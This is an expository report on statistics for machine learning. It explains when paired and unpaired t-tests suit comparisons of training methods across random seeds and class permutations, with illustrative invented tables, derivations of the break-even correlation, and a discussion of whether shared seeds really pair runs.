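# Paired and unpaired significance tests for comparing deep-learning methods across random seeds and class splits

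## What is a trial when two training methods are compared?

A significance test across training runs is a statistical procedure for judging whether one training method works better than another, or whether chance could easily have produced the gap between them. Researchers need such tests because training a neural network involves random choices, so two networks trained with the same code and data usually differ a little in accuracy. A researcher who proposes a new method B therefore trains both B and the existing method A several times and compares their average accuracies.

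Suppose the averages favour B by one point, as in these invented results from an image-classification experiment.

| Trial | Method A, accuracy (%) | Method B, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| 2 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| 3 | 70.4 | 71.9 |
| 4 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| 5 | 71.8 | 72.9 |
| Mean | 71.8 | 72.8 |

The usual way to judge whether the gain is real is a t-test, which compares the gap between the averages with the scatter of the scores. It has a paired and an unpaired form. The paired t-test matches the two scores in each row and uses the five differences. The unpaired t-test treats the columns as two independent groups of five. On the same numbers, one form can give a significant result and the other a non-significant one. The right form depends on how the researcher produced the runs.

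### Runs, seeds and trials

A *run* is one complete training of one method from scratch, followed by one evaluation on the test set, which yields a single score such as 71.2. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, call this a "seed replicate" and treat it as one draw from a distribution of possible scores. To see the shape of those distributions, they repeated each of 186 experiments 100 times, for 18,600 runs in all. They note that most studies use only three to ten runs per experiment.

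A *random seed* is the number that starts a random-number generator. The generator is a fixed calculation, so seed 42 produces the same sequence every time. Training code uses that sequence for its random choices, but how many of them the seed controls depends on the code. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text together, reports results over three seeds. In its training code, the seed set the initial weights and the dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) but did not seed the generator that shuffles the data. All three runs therefore went through the training corpus in the same order, and the reported spread does not include variation from data order. The paper discloses this, but a reader who sees only "three seeds" in a table can't tell.

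A *trial* is one repetition of the comparison, with one run of each method. Each row of the table above is a trial. If the researcher started both runs in row 1 from seed 1, both in row 2 from seed 2, and so on, the two runs in each row share a seed. If the researcher used ten different seeds instead, the two runs share nothing, but each row is still a trial.

### Class permutations and class splits

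In some fields, mainly class-incremental learning, trials differ in the arrangement of the classes as well as in the seed. In class-incremental learning, the model learns the classes in successive groups, called tasks, rather than all at once. For example, 100 kinds of object might be divided into ten tasks of ten. After the last task, the model must assign each test image to one of all 100 classes without being told which task the image belongs to. In the set-up that *Essentials for Class Incremental Learning* (2021) defines, the complete data are available only for the newest classes, and a small memory buffer holds a few examples of the older ones. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. The survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) reports that training directly on new classes erases what the model had learned about earlier ones and drastically reduces its accuracy.

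A *class permutation* is the order in which the classes appear, or their assignment to successive tasks. With six classes in three tasks, one permutation might start with cats and dogs, go on to cars and trucks and end with apples and pears, while another starts with cats and cars. For this case, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, counted 6!/(2!·2!·2!) = 90 permutations, since the order of classes within a task does not matter. They ran all 90, and in their example the easiest and the hardest differed in accuracy by up to 20%. Common practice is to sample three to five permutations, often from three fixed seeds. A "seed" in this literature may therefore stand for a class order, and a reader has to check what else it controls.

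A *class split* divides the classes into groups with different roles. To test whether a classifier can recognise unfamiliar objects, a researcher might train it on six of ten classes and hold back the other four as "unknown". Holding back a different four would give a different class split. In machine unlearning, which aims to remove something from a trained model, the split separates the classes to forget from the classes to keep.

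### The statistical vocabulary

The *mean* is the ordinary average. The *standard deviation* measures how far single runs typically fall from the mean, which is about 1.05 points for method A in the table and 0.64 for method B. Its square is the *variance*. The *standard error* is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, and it measures how far the mean is likely to be from the value that endless repetition would give. For method A that is 1.05/√5, or 0.47 points. The standard deviation indicates how much spread to expect in future runs, while the standard error shrinks as more runs are added. According to the University of Edinburgh course notes *Error bars*, papers are sometimes unclear about whether "±" denotes the standard deviation or the standard error.

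A *confidence interval* is a range around the average, computed from the standard error. If the whole experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true mean. With a great many runs, the interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With few runs the multiplier has to be larger, because the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate. Its size depends on the *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent pieces of information behind the variance estimate. Deviations from an average always sum to zero, so any four of method A's five deviations determine the fifth, and five runs leave four degrees of freedom. The multiplier is then 2.78, and it rises to 4.30 for three runs. Method A's interval is 70.5 to 73.1, and method B's is 72.0 to 73.6.

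The overlap between the two intervals does not show that the comparison is undecided. The University of Edinburgh notes call that inference common but usually wrong, and give an example in which two finished models are scored on 1,000 test examples. If one model's loss is lower by 0.1 on every example, that model is clearly better, even if the standard error of each model's average loss is 0.5. Separate intervals measure how well each average is known, but not how the two models' scores vary together across examples.

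A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, normally that the two methods have the same expected score. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming that the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. A p-value of 0.03 means that two equally good methods would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about 3% of such experiments. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

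People misread p-values so often that the American Statistical Association issued a statement of principles in 2016. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) reproduces three of these principles. A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, so p = 0.03 does not mean B is 97% likely to be better. It also does not measure the size or importance of an effect, because with enough runs, a gain of 0.01 points can produce a tiny p-value. Scientific and business decisions should not rest only on whether p passes a threshold.

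### What makes the scores vary

Most of the variation between runs comes from a few sources. The network's weights start at random values, and the training examples arrive in a random order. Data augmentation alters the examples at random, for instance by cropping or flipping images, and dropout turns off random units. The dataset is itself a sample, and another sample of the same kind would have given a different score. Researchers also tune hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, and a repeated search may end on different values. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run, which changes the rounding errors. Code that uses no random numbers can therefore give different results on the same data.

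*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) is the standard measurement of these sources. It covers five tasks: classifying small images, marking out objects in photographs, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each task, the researchers fixed the hyperparameters at reasonable values. They then varied one source at a time, changing its seed 200 times and keeping everything else the same. To vary the data, they used the bootstrap, which draws a new training set with replacement from the available examples and tests on examples left out of the draw.

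Resampling the data produced the most variance. The initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as the order of the examples. Half the variance is about 70% of the standard deviation, so the effect of the weights was hardly negligible. The team also ran 20 independent tuning searches with each of three popular search methods, which on average produced as much variance as the initial weights. The total variance was about as large as the typical improvement of one paper over the last in a record of published results.

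Much of the data effect comes from which examples happen to be in the test set. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and the test set has 1,000 examples, this chance alone gives the measured accuracy a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/1000), just under one percentage point. With 10,000 examples it is 0.3 points. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this binomial formula came close to the spread they observed on their three classification tasks. In both language tasks, they started from the same pretrained BERT, a language model from 2018, and re-initialised only the small classifier on top, so their figure for initial weights is weak evidence about training a language model from scratch.

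Two later measurements partly fill that gap, and both suggest that the sources of variation overlap. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models, five for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources were independent, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. With five models per condition, these estimates are too rough to show whether weights or data order matters more, but the lower combined figure is consistent with what others have found.

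The evidence is firmer for image generators. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) evaluated them by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images. The standard deviation of FID between runs was 0.34 when varying the random noise that this type of training adds at every step, 0.29 when varying the initial weights and 0.22 when varying the data order. It was 0.44 when all three varied, compared with the 0.50 expected if the three sources were independent. The paper also reports 24 training runs with every seed fixed, so that only hardware arithmetic could differ. The final weights differed by 5 to 6% of their size, but the standard deviation of FID was only 0.05, less than the variation from generating a fresh set of images with the same network.

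The effects of different sources of randomness overlap because training amplifies small disturbances. Coakley and Gundersen cite Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single weight by the smallest amount the machine can represent is enough to produce a substantially different outcome. One source of randomness can therefore scatter the runs nearly as widely as all of them together. A second source then adds little, so a researcher who fixes one source cannot expect the total variance to fall by that source's measured share.

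### Trained models and training methods

A claim that "B beats A" can refer to two trained models or to two methods of training models. The distinction goes back to Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*. For example, a company that builds one trained blood-cell classifier into every instrument it sells wants the best classifier. A company that sells an e-mail program that learns each user's junk mail wants the best learning procedure, because the program trains anew on each customer's messages. Williams condenses Dietterich's nine questions to three: comparing predictors on a single task, learning algorithms on a single task, and learning algorithms across several tasks.

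When two finished models are compared, chance affects only which examples ended up in the test set. The models' results can be compared on each test example, and there may be thousands of them. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that people comparing models bought through an online service are in this position, because they cannot retrain the models. When two methods are compared, chance also affects training, since each model is only one of many that its method could have produced.

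The better of two finished models can come from the worse training method. Coakley and Gundersen recount a 2017 study by Reimers and Gurevych of two systems that find names in text, with published F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 90.94% and 91.21%. When Reimers and Gurevych retrained both systems with many seeds, the one with the lower published score had the better distribution of scores. The published scores may well have ranked the two finished models correctly, but they ranked the methods wrongly.

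Significance tests across random seeds and class splits compare training methods, but usually in a narrower sense than Dietterich's. His null hypothesis is that two learning algorithms have equal error rates on average over randomly drawn training sets. Most deep-learning experiments keep one training set and one test set and change only the seeds, so they test whether method B does better than method A on that dataset, averaged over the random choices in training.

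When two training methods are compared, each independently trained run counts as one trial. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, set this out for the case where each run gets its own test sample. The variance of a run's score is then the sum of the variance from retraining and the variance from the finite test sample. A larger test set reduces only the sampling variance, and only more runs can average out the retraining variance. A comparison with five trials therefore has five scores per method, however many thousand test images go into each score.

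## How do the paired and unpaired t-tests work, and when do they disagree?

Both forms of the t-test divide the gap between the two methods' average scores by an estimate of that gap's standard error. The ratio is the *t statistic*. For example, a gap of one point with a standard error of half a point gives t = 2. The two forms differ in how they estimate the standard error and in how many degrees of freedom that estimate has. Either difference alone can change whether a result is significant at the 0.05 level.

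### The t distribution

At the start of the twentieth century, researchers with only a few measurements usually computed the standard deviation and then used tables of the normal curve, as if that standard deviation were exact. But the standard deviation of a small sample can be too small by chance, which makes an ordinary difference look large when divided by it.

W. S. Gosset, who worked for the Guinness brewery and published as "Student", derived the curve that such a ratio follows when the measurements come from a normal distribution. His 1908 paper, *The Probable Error of a Mean*, tabulated it for samples of four to ten. The curve has heavier tails than the normal curve. For a sample of ten, the odds that the true mean lies less than 1.3 standard deviations above the sample mean are about 550 to 1. The normal curve gives odds of 7,000 to 1, which Student warned creates "a false feeling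 of security". To check his curve, he wrote the heights and finger lengths of 3,000 criminals on pieces of cardboard, shuffled them, and dealt them into 750 samples of four. The 750 ratios followed the predicted curve closely for both measurements.

The modern t distribution is this curve with a slight change of scale, and its shape depends only on the degrees of freedom. The p-value of a t-test is the share of the area under the curve at least as far from zero as the observed t, in either direction. With fewer degrees of freedom the tails are heavier, so the same t gives a larger p-value.

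### The paired test

Suppose a researcher trains two class-incremental methods on the same five class permutations and gets these invented accuracies.

| Class permutation | Method A (%) | Method B (%) | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 64.0 | 64.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 58.0 | 59.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 66.0 | 66.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 62.0 | 63.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation | 3.16 | 2.88 | 0.32 |

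The paired test uses only the last column. The five differences have a mean of 1.0, and their deviations from it are 0, −0.2, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.2. The squares of these deviations add up to 0.40, and dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives a variance of 0.10, hence a standard deviation of 0.316. The standard error of the mean difference is 0.316/√5 = 0.141, and so

t = 1.0 / 0.141 = 7.07.

With five differences, the paired test has four degrees of freedom (n − 1 for n pairs), and the p-value is about 0.002. The 95% confidence interval for B's gain is 1.0 ± 2.78 × 0.141, or 0.6 to 1.4 points.

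The paired t-test is a one-sample t-test on the differences, with a hypothesized mean of zero. *T Test*, a software manual page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives formulas of the same form for both tests.

### The unpaired test

The unpaired test sets the last column aside and works from the spread within each method. A's five scores have a variance of 10.0 and B's have 8.3. In its original form the test assumes that both methods have the same true variance, and it pools the two estimates, weighting each by its degrees of freedom. With equal numbers of runs, the pooled variance is the plain average, 9.15. The standard error of the gap is then √(9.15 × (1/5 + 1/5)) = 1.91, which gives

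t = 1.0 / 1.91 = 0.52.

The unpaired test has 2n − 2 degrees of freedom, which is eight here because each method contributes four. The p-value is about 0.6, and the 95% interval runs from −3.4 to 5.4 points. On the same ten scores, the paired test gives strong evidence that B is better, while the unpaired test gives none.

Two training methods need not be equally variable, and a new method may well be less stable than the one it replaces. Welch's version of the unpaired test drops the assumption of equal variances. Write vA and vB for the two sample variances, and m and n for the two numbers of runs. The standard error is √(vA/m + vB/n), and the degrees of freedom are

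(vA/m + vB/n)² / [ (vA/m)²/(m − 1) + (vB/n)²/(n − 1) ].

When both methods have n runs, Welch's standard error equals the pooled one, so the two tests give the same t and differ only in their degrees of freedom. Welch's formula for the degrees of freedom simplifies to (n − 1)(vA + vB)²/(vA² + vB²), which always lies between n − 1 and 2n − 2. In the permutation example it gives 7.9, close to the pooled test's 8. In the table that opened the report, where the two variances were 1.10 and 0.41, it gives 6.6. NIST prints an example with 249 values in each column and standard deviations of 6.4 and 480. Both tests give t = 22.76, but the degrees of freedom fall from 496 in the pooled test to 248 in Welch's, the same as in a paired test.

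Welch's version therefore has little disadvantage when the variances are equal. It matters more when the numbers of runs differ, for example when a researcher has ten runs of an old baseline but only three of a new method that takes more compute. If the new method's results also vary more, the pooled formula understates the standard error and produces too many false positives.

### Why the two standard errors differ

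The permutations in the example vary a lot in difficulty. Permutation 3 is hard for both methods and permutation 4 is easy for both, so each column spreads over about eight points while the gap between the columns hardly moves. The algebra behind this takes three lines. Let a and b be the deviations of A's and B's scores from their true means. The variance of the difference is the average value of (a − b)², and expanding the square gives

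Var(A − B) = average of a² + average of b² − 2 × average of ab

= Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The last term, the *covariance*, is positive when the two scores tend to be high together and low together. When the scores are independent, it is zero and the variances add, as the unpaired test assumes. In the example, the sample covariance is 9.1, so the variance of the differences is 10.0 + 8.3 − 18.2 = 0.1, the same value computed directly for the paired test.

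Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation ρ, which runs from −1 to 1. If both methods have the same variance σ², the identity becomes

Var(A − B) = 2σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

The standard error of the mean difference is therefore √(2σ²/n) × √(1 − ρ). The first factor is the unpaired standard error, so pairing multiplies it by √(1 − ρ). The paired standard error is 71% of the unpaired one at ρ = 0.5, 50% at ρ = 0.75, and 32% at ρ = 0.9. The invented permutations have an unrealistically high ρ of 0.999, and their paired standard error is about 7% of the unpaired one.

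*Geographic pair-matching in large-scale cluster randomized trials*, on medical trials that assign whole communities to a treatment, expresses the same formula as a relative efficiency of 1/(1 − ρ). For training runs, this means that one paired trial is as precise as five unpaired trials if ρ = 0.8, leaving degrees of freedom aside. When the variances are unequal, 2Cov(A, B)/(Var(A) + Var(B)) replaces ρ and can be much smaller. If A's standard deviation is three times B's and their correlation is 0.9, this quantity is only 0.54. Pairing then removes only about half the variance of the difference, despite the high correlation, because A's results vary much more than B's.

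Williams derives the cancellation from a model in which each score is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the method, an effect of the shared condition and independent noise. Subtracting one method's score from the other's removes the overall mean and the shared effect, leaving the difference between the methods plus two noise terms. If the shared condition is a class permutation, its difficulty cancels no matter how large it is. In this model, the correlation between the two methods' scores equals the variance of the shared effect divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. Pairing therefore helps when the shared effect varies a lot and the noise is small. If a permutation suits one method better than the other, that part of its effect does not cancel and rightly stays in the spread of the differences.

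Student met the same effect in the first example he published. A drug trial had recorded how much extra sleep each of ten patients gained on two drugs. The gains had standard deviations of 1.70 and 1.90 hours for the separate drugs, but only 1.17 for the differences within patients. Student thought this was because the drugs probably acted similarly on the same patient, "so that there is correlation between the results". The correlation across the ten patients is 0.80. By today's formulas, the paired test on those data gives t = 4.06 with 9 degrees of freedom and p = 0.003, while the unpaired test gives t = 1.86 with 18 degrees of freedom and p = 0.08. *The First t-Test* (Senn and Richardson, 1994) recounts that Student had the drugs' names wrong, though his arithmetic is sound. The mistake passed into R. A. Fisher's textbook, and a reader wrote to Fisher about it in 1934.

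In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) trained a simulated government to set taxes for an economy of 100 households, with and without a universal basic income, and ran both versions on the same 22 seeds. When the government was trained to balance output against equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The 95% interval for that change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, and −0.097 to 0.018 when the analysis treated the 44 runs as independent. The estimate is the same in both analyses because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. The two versions' results correlated very strongly across seeds in this simulator, but one simulator is weak evidence that the same would hold for ordinary network training.

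Appendix C.2 of Bouthillier and colleagues recommends pairing but gives the wrong standard deviation for the difference between two unpaired scores. It uses σA + σB, but the variances add, so the correct expression is √(σA² + σB²). The paper's main text adds the variances correctly when it sets out a significance threshold. When both methods have the same σ, the appendix gives 2σ instead of 1.41σ, which overstates the unpaired spread by 41% and therefore also overstates the benefit of pairing. The appendix also notes that the paired spread is never larger than σA + σB. This is true at every correlation, including negative ones, where pairing does harm, so it doesn't show that pairing helps.

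### When the scores are uncorrelated

In the second invented example, the class order is fixed and only the seed changes. Each seed is used for one run of A and one run of B.

| Seed | Method A (%) | Method B (%) | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 | 70.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 70.6 | 71.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 70.2 | 70.7 | 0.5 |
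| Variance | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The covariance between the columns is zero here, so the variance of the differences is the sum of the two columns' variances. Both tests therefore have a standard error of √(0.19/5) = 0.195, and both give t = 0.5/0.195 = 2.56. The p-values differ because the tests have different degrees of freedom. The paired test has four and gives a p-value of about 0.062, while the unpaired test has eight and gives about 0.033. The 95% interval for B's gain is −0.04 to 1.04 points in the paired analysis and 0.05 to 0.95 in the unpaired one.

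The paired test loses some power because it estimates the spread from five differences instead of ten scores. This loss is small compared with the gain from pairing when the paired scores are strongly correlated, but there is no gain when they are uncorrelated.

Advice in favour of pairing often ignores the loss of degrees of freedom. Sharma writes that at zero correlation paired evaluation reduces to independent evaluation without loss of efficiency. That is true of the variance of the estimated gap, which is all the paper's formulas cover, but the interval also depends on the degrees of freedom. With Sharma's 22 seeds the difference hardly matters, because the paired interval would be only 3% wider. Bouthillier and colleagues advise, "In doubt, it is better to pair", and say that pairing does no harm even where it does little good. This advice is too strong for t-tests with three or five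 runs, since their recommended procedure is not a t-test and calls for 29 runs per method.

*Power in pairs*, a study of tests for differences in gene activity, gives some evidence that losing degrees of freedom to pairing matters in practice. It found that power generally rose with the proportion of subjects who supplied paired samples, except when only about 5% did so and the influence of the individual subject was weak. The study's explanation is that each paired subject uses up a degree of freedom, and so few pairs could not make up for that loss. Comparisons of training runs do not usually mix paired and unpaired data, so the finding supports the mechanism more than any particular number.

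### The break-even correlation

How strong must the correlation be before pairing is worth its cost? Write t(k) for the multiplier of a 95% interval with k degrees of freedom, and suppose that the two methods have equal variance σ². The half-widths of the two intervals are then, on average,

paired: t(n − 1) × √(2σ²/n) × √(1 − ρ)

unpaired: t(2n − 2) × √(2σ²/n).

The common factor cancels, and the paired interval is the narrower one when t(n − 1) × √(1 − ρ) is less than t(2n − 2). Squaring both sides and solving for ρ gives the break-even value

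ρ* = 1 − [t(2n − 2) / t(n − 1)]².

| Trials (n) | Multiplier, paired | Multiplier, unpaired | Extra width of paired interval if ρ = 0 | Break-even correlation ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.78 | 55% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 2.45 | 30% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 2.31 | 20% | 0.31 |
| 7 | 2.45 | 2.18 | 12% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.10 | 8% | 0.14 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 2.02 | 3% | 0.06 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 2.00 | 2% | 0.04 |

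With three trials, pairing narrows the interval on average only if the correlation exceeds about 0.58. With ten trials the threshold is 0.14, and with thirty almost any positive correlation is enough. These thresholds are based on the average squared width. Using the average width instead lowers them somewhat, to 0.53 at three trials and 0.27 at five, because an interval from very few pairs is more often short by luck.

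These thresholds concern expected precision, not validity. A paired test on matched runs keeps its 5% false-positive rate whether ρ is 0.9, 0.1 or negative, provided its other assumptions hold. Below the break-even value, it is expected to be less precise than an unpaired test on the same number of independent runs.

The researcher also should not choose the test based on the sample correlation, because a correlation computed from five pairs is very imprecise. When the true correlation is zero, the sample correlation has a standard deviation of 0.5 and exceeds the break-even value of 0.31 about three times in ten. Running both tests and reporting the smaller p-value is worse, since it pushes the false-positive rate above 5%. The expected correlation has to come from earlier experiments or from knowledge of what the paired runs share. If they share only a seed, the correlation has to be measured.

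### What each test assumes

The paired test assumes that the pairs are independent of one another and that the differences are normally distributed. It does not assume that each method's scores are normal or that the two methods have equal variances. For example, if some class permutations are easy, with accuracies around 70%, and others are hard, with accuracies around 55%, each method's scores form two clusters and are far from normal. The test is still sound if B beats A by about a percentage point on every permutation, with small and roughly normal variation in the difference.

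The unpaired test assumes that all runs are independent, both within each method and between the methods, and that each method's scores are roughly normal. The pooled version also assumes equal variances. If the two methods' runs share a class permutation, they are not independent of each other, and the unpaired standard error is wrong. When the scores are positively correlated, it is too large, so false positives become rarer than 5% and real gains go undetected, as in the permutation example. A negative correlation can arise when permutations that favour one method handicap the other. The standard error is then too small, and false positives exceed 5%.

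Student thought that only a very extreme departure from normality would cause serious error, because when a distribution is not normal, an unusual value that shifts the mean tends to raise the standard deviation too, and the two effects partly offset each other. In the permutation example, if B had scored 68.0 instead of 63.2 on permutation 5, its average gain would have been 1.96 points instead of 1.0. But the paired p-value would have risen from 0.002 to 0.13, because the one large difference inflates the standard deviation of the five differences. An outlier of this kind is more likely to make the test miss a real improvement than detect a false one.

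Williams recommends the usual check for normality, a quantile-quantile plot. It plots the sorted differences against the values expected from a normal distribution. Williams used one to compare two classifiers on 176 averaged test cases and found heavy tails. With only five differences, almost any pattern in the plot is compatible with a normal distribution, so the researcher has to rely on what similar experiments have shown.

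The pairs must also come from the experiment itself. Suppose the ten scores in the second example had come from ten separate seeds, with nothing linking A's runs to B's. The pairing of scores in each row would then be arbitrary. The unpaired test gives p = 0.033 whatever the order of the scores, but the paired test gives 0.0004 if both columns are sorted from lowest to highest and 0.14 if one of them is reversed. No program can detect from the scores alone whether the pairs are real. The NIST software runs an unpaired test unless the user types the keyword PAIRED, and the paired calculation will run on any two columns of the same length.

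## Does using the same random seed for both methods make their runs paired?

Researchers often run methods A and B on the same seeds, say 1 to 5, and treat the two runs with each seed as a pair. A paired t-test on these pairs is valid because the researchers match the runs before seeing any scores. But the pairing improves precision only if seeds that suit A also tend to suit B, and using the same seed number does not guarantee that.

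### What a shared seed shares

Many training programs draw all their random numbers in sequence from one generator. A typical program uses the first numbers to set the initial weights, layer by layer, and later ones to shuffle the examples, alter the images and apply dropout. Two runs with the same seed make the same random choices only as long as they use each number in the sequence for the same purpose.

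If A and B use the same seed and differ only in learning rate, both runs start from identical weights and see identical batches. But if B has an extra layer with 1,000 weights, initializing that layer uses 1,000 random numbers that A does not use, so every later random choice in B comes from 1,000 places further along the sequence. The layers created after the new one start from different weights, and the examples arrive in a different order. Apart from the initial weights of the earlier layers, the two runs have no more in common than runs with different seeds.

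The remedy is to give each purpose its own generator, or *stream*, with its own seed.

| How B differs from A | Shared with one generator | Shared with separate streams |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate or loss function | Initial weights, batches, augmentation | The same |
| Added dropout | Initial weights; batches and augmentation drift apart during training | Initial weights, batches, augmentation |
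| One extra layer | Weights of the layers created before it | Those weights, batches, augmentation |
| Different architecture | Almost nothing | Batches, augmentation |

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, used a separate seed for each source of randomness, such as the initial weights and the data order. Bouthillier and colleagues seeded the data order, augmentation and data splits separately, but in their version of PyTorch the model used a single global generator. They therefore seeded that generator once before creating the weights and again for dropout. To check this, they varied each source over five seeds, ran every seed five times, and interrupted and resumed further runs after each epoch (one pass through the training data). These checks uncovered many bugs, so a researcher who relies on shared seeds should at least compare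 the initial weights and the first few batches of the two runs.

Separate streams cannot match the initial weights of networks with different shapes. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) compared two agents that search a small grid world for a red ball, one with a memory and one without. Both trained on the same 30 seeds, and each seed fixed the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the random numbers for choosing actions. But the agent with a memory has 11,367 weights and the other 2,919, so 8,448 weights have no counterpart. The shared random numbers for actions also soon stop pairing the runs, because once the agents have moved differently, they use the same number to choose actions in different situations. The two runs reliably share only the order of the maps.

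Sometimes the seed cannot control all of the randomness. In *ERRAND* (2026), a comparison of ways to maintain the memory of AI agents, the seed fixes the simulated world in which both methods run, but the servers that host the models still sample their outputs at random, so repeating a seed does not reproduce the scores. Two runs with the same seed are still a valid pair, but they are matched only on the simulated world.

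### Why runs with the same start drift apart

Even if the architectures match, the random-number streams are separate, and both runs begin with the same weights and batches, their final scores may still be almost unrelated, because training amplifies small differences.

Summers and Dinneen demonstrated this with a 14-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained it twice with identical settings, except that in the second run they changed one weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The two accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. Training ended with two different networks, each about 90% accurate.

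They then repeated the one-bit change 100 times, altering a different weight each time. The final accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.26 when every source of randomness varied. Pairs of these networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, and pairs of fully reseeded networks disagreed on 10.7%. The start of training was not especially sensitive, since runs that were identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then received different seeds ended up almost as scattered as runs that differed from the start. In linear models, however, the one-bit change altered no predictions.

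These figures give a rough estimate of the correlation between two runs that share every seed and differ by one bit. The seed's effect is common to both scores, while the remaining variation, with a standard deviation of 0.21, is independent between them. The common part makes up 1 − (0.21/0.26)² = 0.35 of the variance, which is the expected correlation between the two scores. The estimate is loose, since moving both standard deviations by one standard error gives anything from 0.16 to 0.49. It also assumes that the spread of scores around one seed is typical of other seeds. The same calculation gives between 0.09 and 0.48 for the paper's other CIFAR-10 networks and 0.19 for a larger ImageNet classifier.

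Two real methods differ by far more than one bit, so their correlation should be no higher than this and may well be lower. Pairing narrows the confidence interval only if the correlation is above about 0.58 for three trials or 0.31 for five. On these figures, sharing a seed would not narrow the interval at three trials for any of the networks, and at five the correlation would be close to the threshold.

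Rounding differences in the hardware can have the same effect as the one-bit change. Pham, Qian and colleagues trained a large image classifier 16 times on the same machine with all seeds fixed (*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, 2020). The accuracies ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, a spread of 2.9 points. When the seeds were free to vary, the largest spread was 2.8 points. They list several causes, including parallel data loading, which can deliver batches in a different order, and the graphics library, which times several versions of an operation at the start and keeps the fastest. The fastest version may differ from run to run.

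Seeds mattered a great deal for the small networks in the same study. LeNet5, for example, had a spread of 90.4 points with free seeds and 1.2 points with fixed ones, because four of the 16 free-seed runs barely learned anything. Pham and colleagues attribute those failures to the initial weights. A seed that produces bad initial weights would probably hurt both methods, so pairing would remove a large source of noise.

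Hardware effects are not always so large. Dufour and colleagues' image generators varied far less when every seed was fixed than when seeds were free, and on Reveron-Fonseca's laptop processor, repeating a seed reproduces the weights bit for bit. Summers and Dinneen could also switch off the variation from the graphics library, which reduced speed by about 15%. But exact arithmetic does not solve the problem when comparing methods A and B, because the difference between them is itself a disturbance that training amplifies like any other.

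In *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics*, Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues (2026) save computation by skipping the weight update for training examples whose loss has settled. They compare this method with ordinary training on seeds 0, 1 and 2 and report paired statistics. They also measured the distance between the weights of a run and those of the ordinary run with the same seed, which was about 54 at epoch 20 and between 29 and 37 at epoch 200. The published algorithm skips nothing until after epoch 30, so if the code follows it, the two runs had separated while both were still doing ordinary training. Non-deterministic arithmetic could explain this, as could extra random draws in the method's additional pass over the data.

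Networks with different weights could still have similar accuracies if some seeds were better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) tested this by training many CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their seed and scoring each on two separate portions of data. After short training, networks that did well on one portion tended to do well on the other. After 64 epochs the correlation had nearly vanished, and the best network on the first portion was no better than average on the second. With long training, a lucky seed is mostly one whose network gets a few more of the particular images it is tested on right. Such a seed would help both methods only if both networks got the same images right for the same reason.

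Knopov and Shvai looked for such agreement in four runs, two methods with two seeds each. The networks scored how familiar each test image looked. Scores from the two methods correlated at 0.878 when the runs shared a seed and 0.876 when they didn't. The methods agreed because some images look more familiar than others, and sharing a seed did not measurably increase the agreement. Four runs are few, but the result is consistent with the instability experiments.

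### The case for pairing by seed

Bouthillier and colleagues nevertheless call pairing "highly recommended". In their procedure, a researcher planning ten runs of each method draws ten different splits of the data into training and test sets, trains both methods on every split, and uses the same seed for all other random choices within a pair. They concede that sharing the initial weights helps little when the architectures differ. Most of the benefit should come from sharing the splits, since resampling the data caused more variance than any other source they measured. Sharing a class permutation, like sharing a data split, is a stronger basis for pairing than sharing only a seed.

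The best direct evidence for pairing by seed comes from Sharma, who trained a simulated government to set taxes with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both versions. The government's goal was to raise economic output, reduce inequality, or balance the two. The correlation between the two versions' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99.

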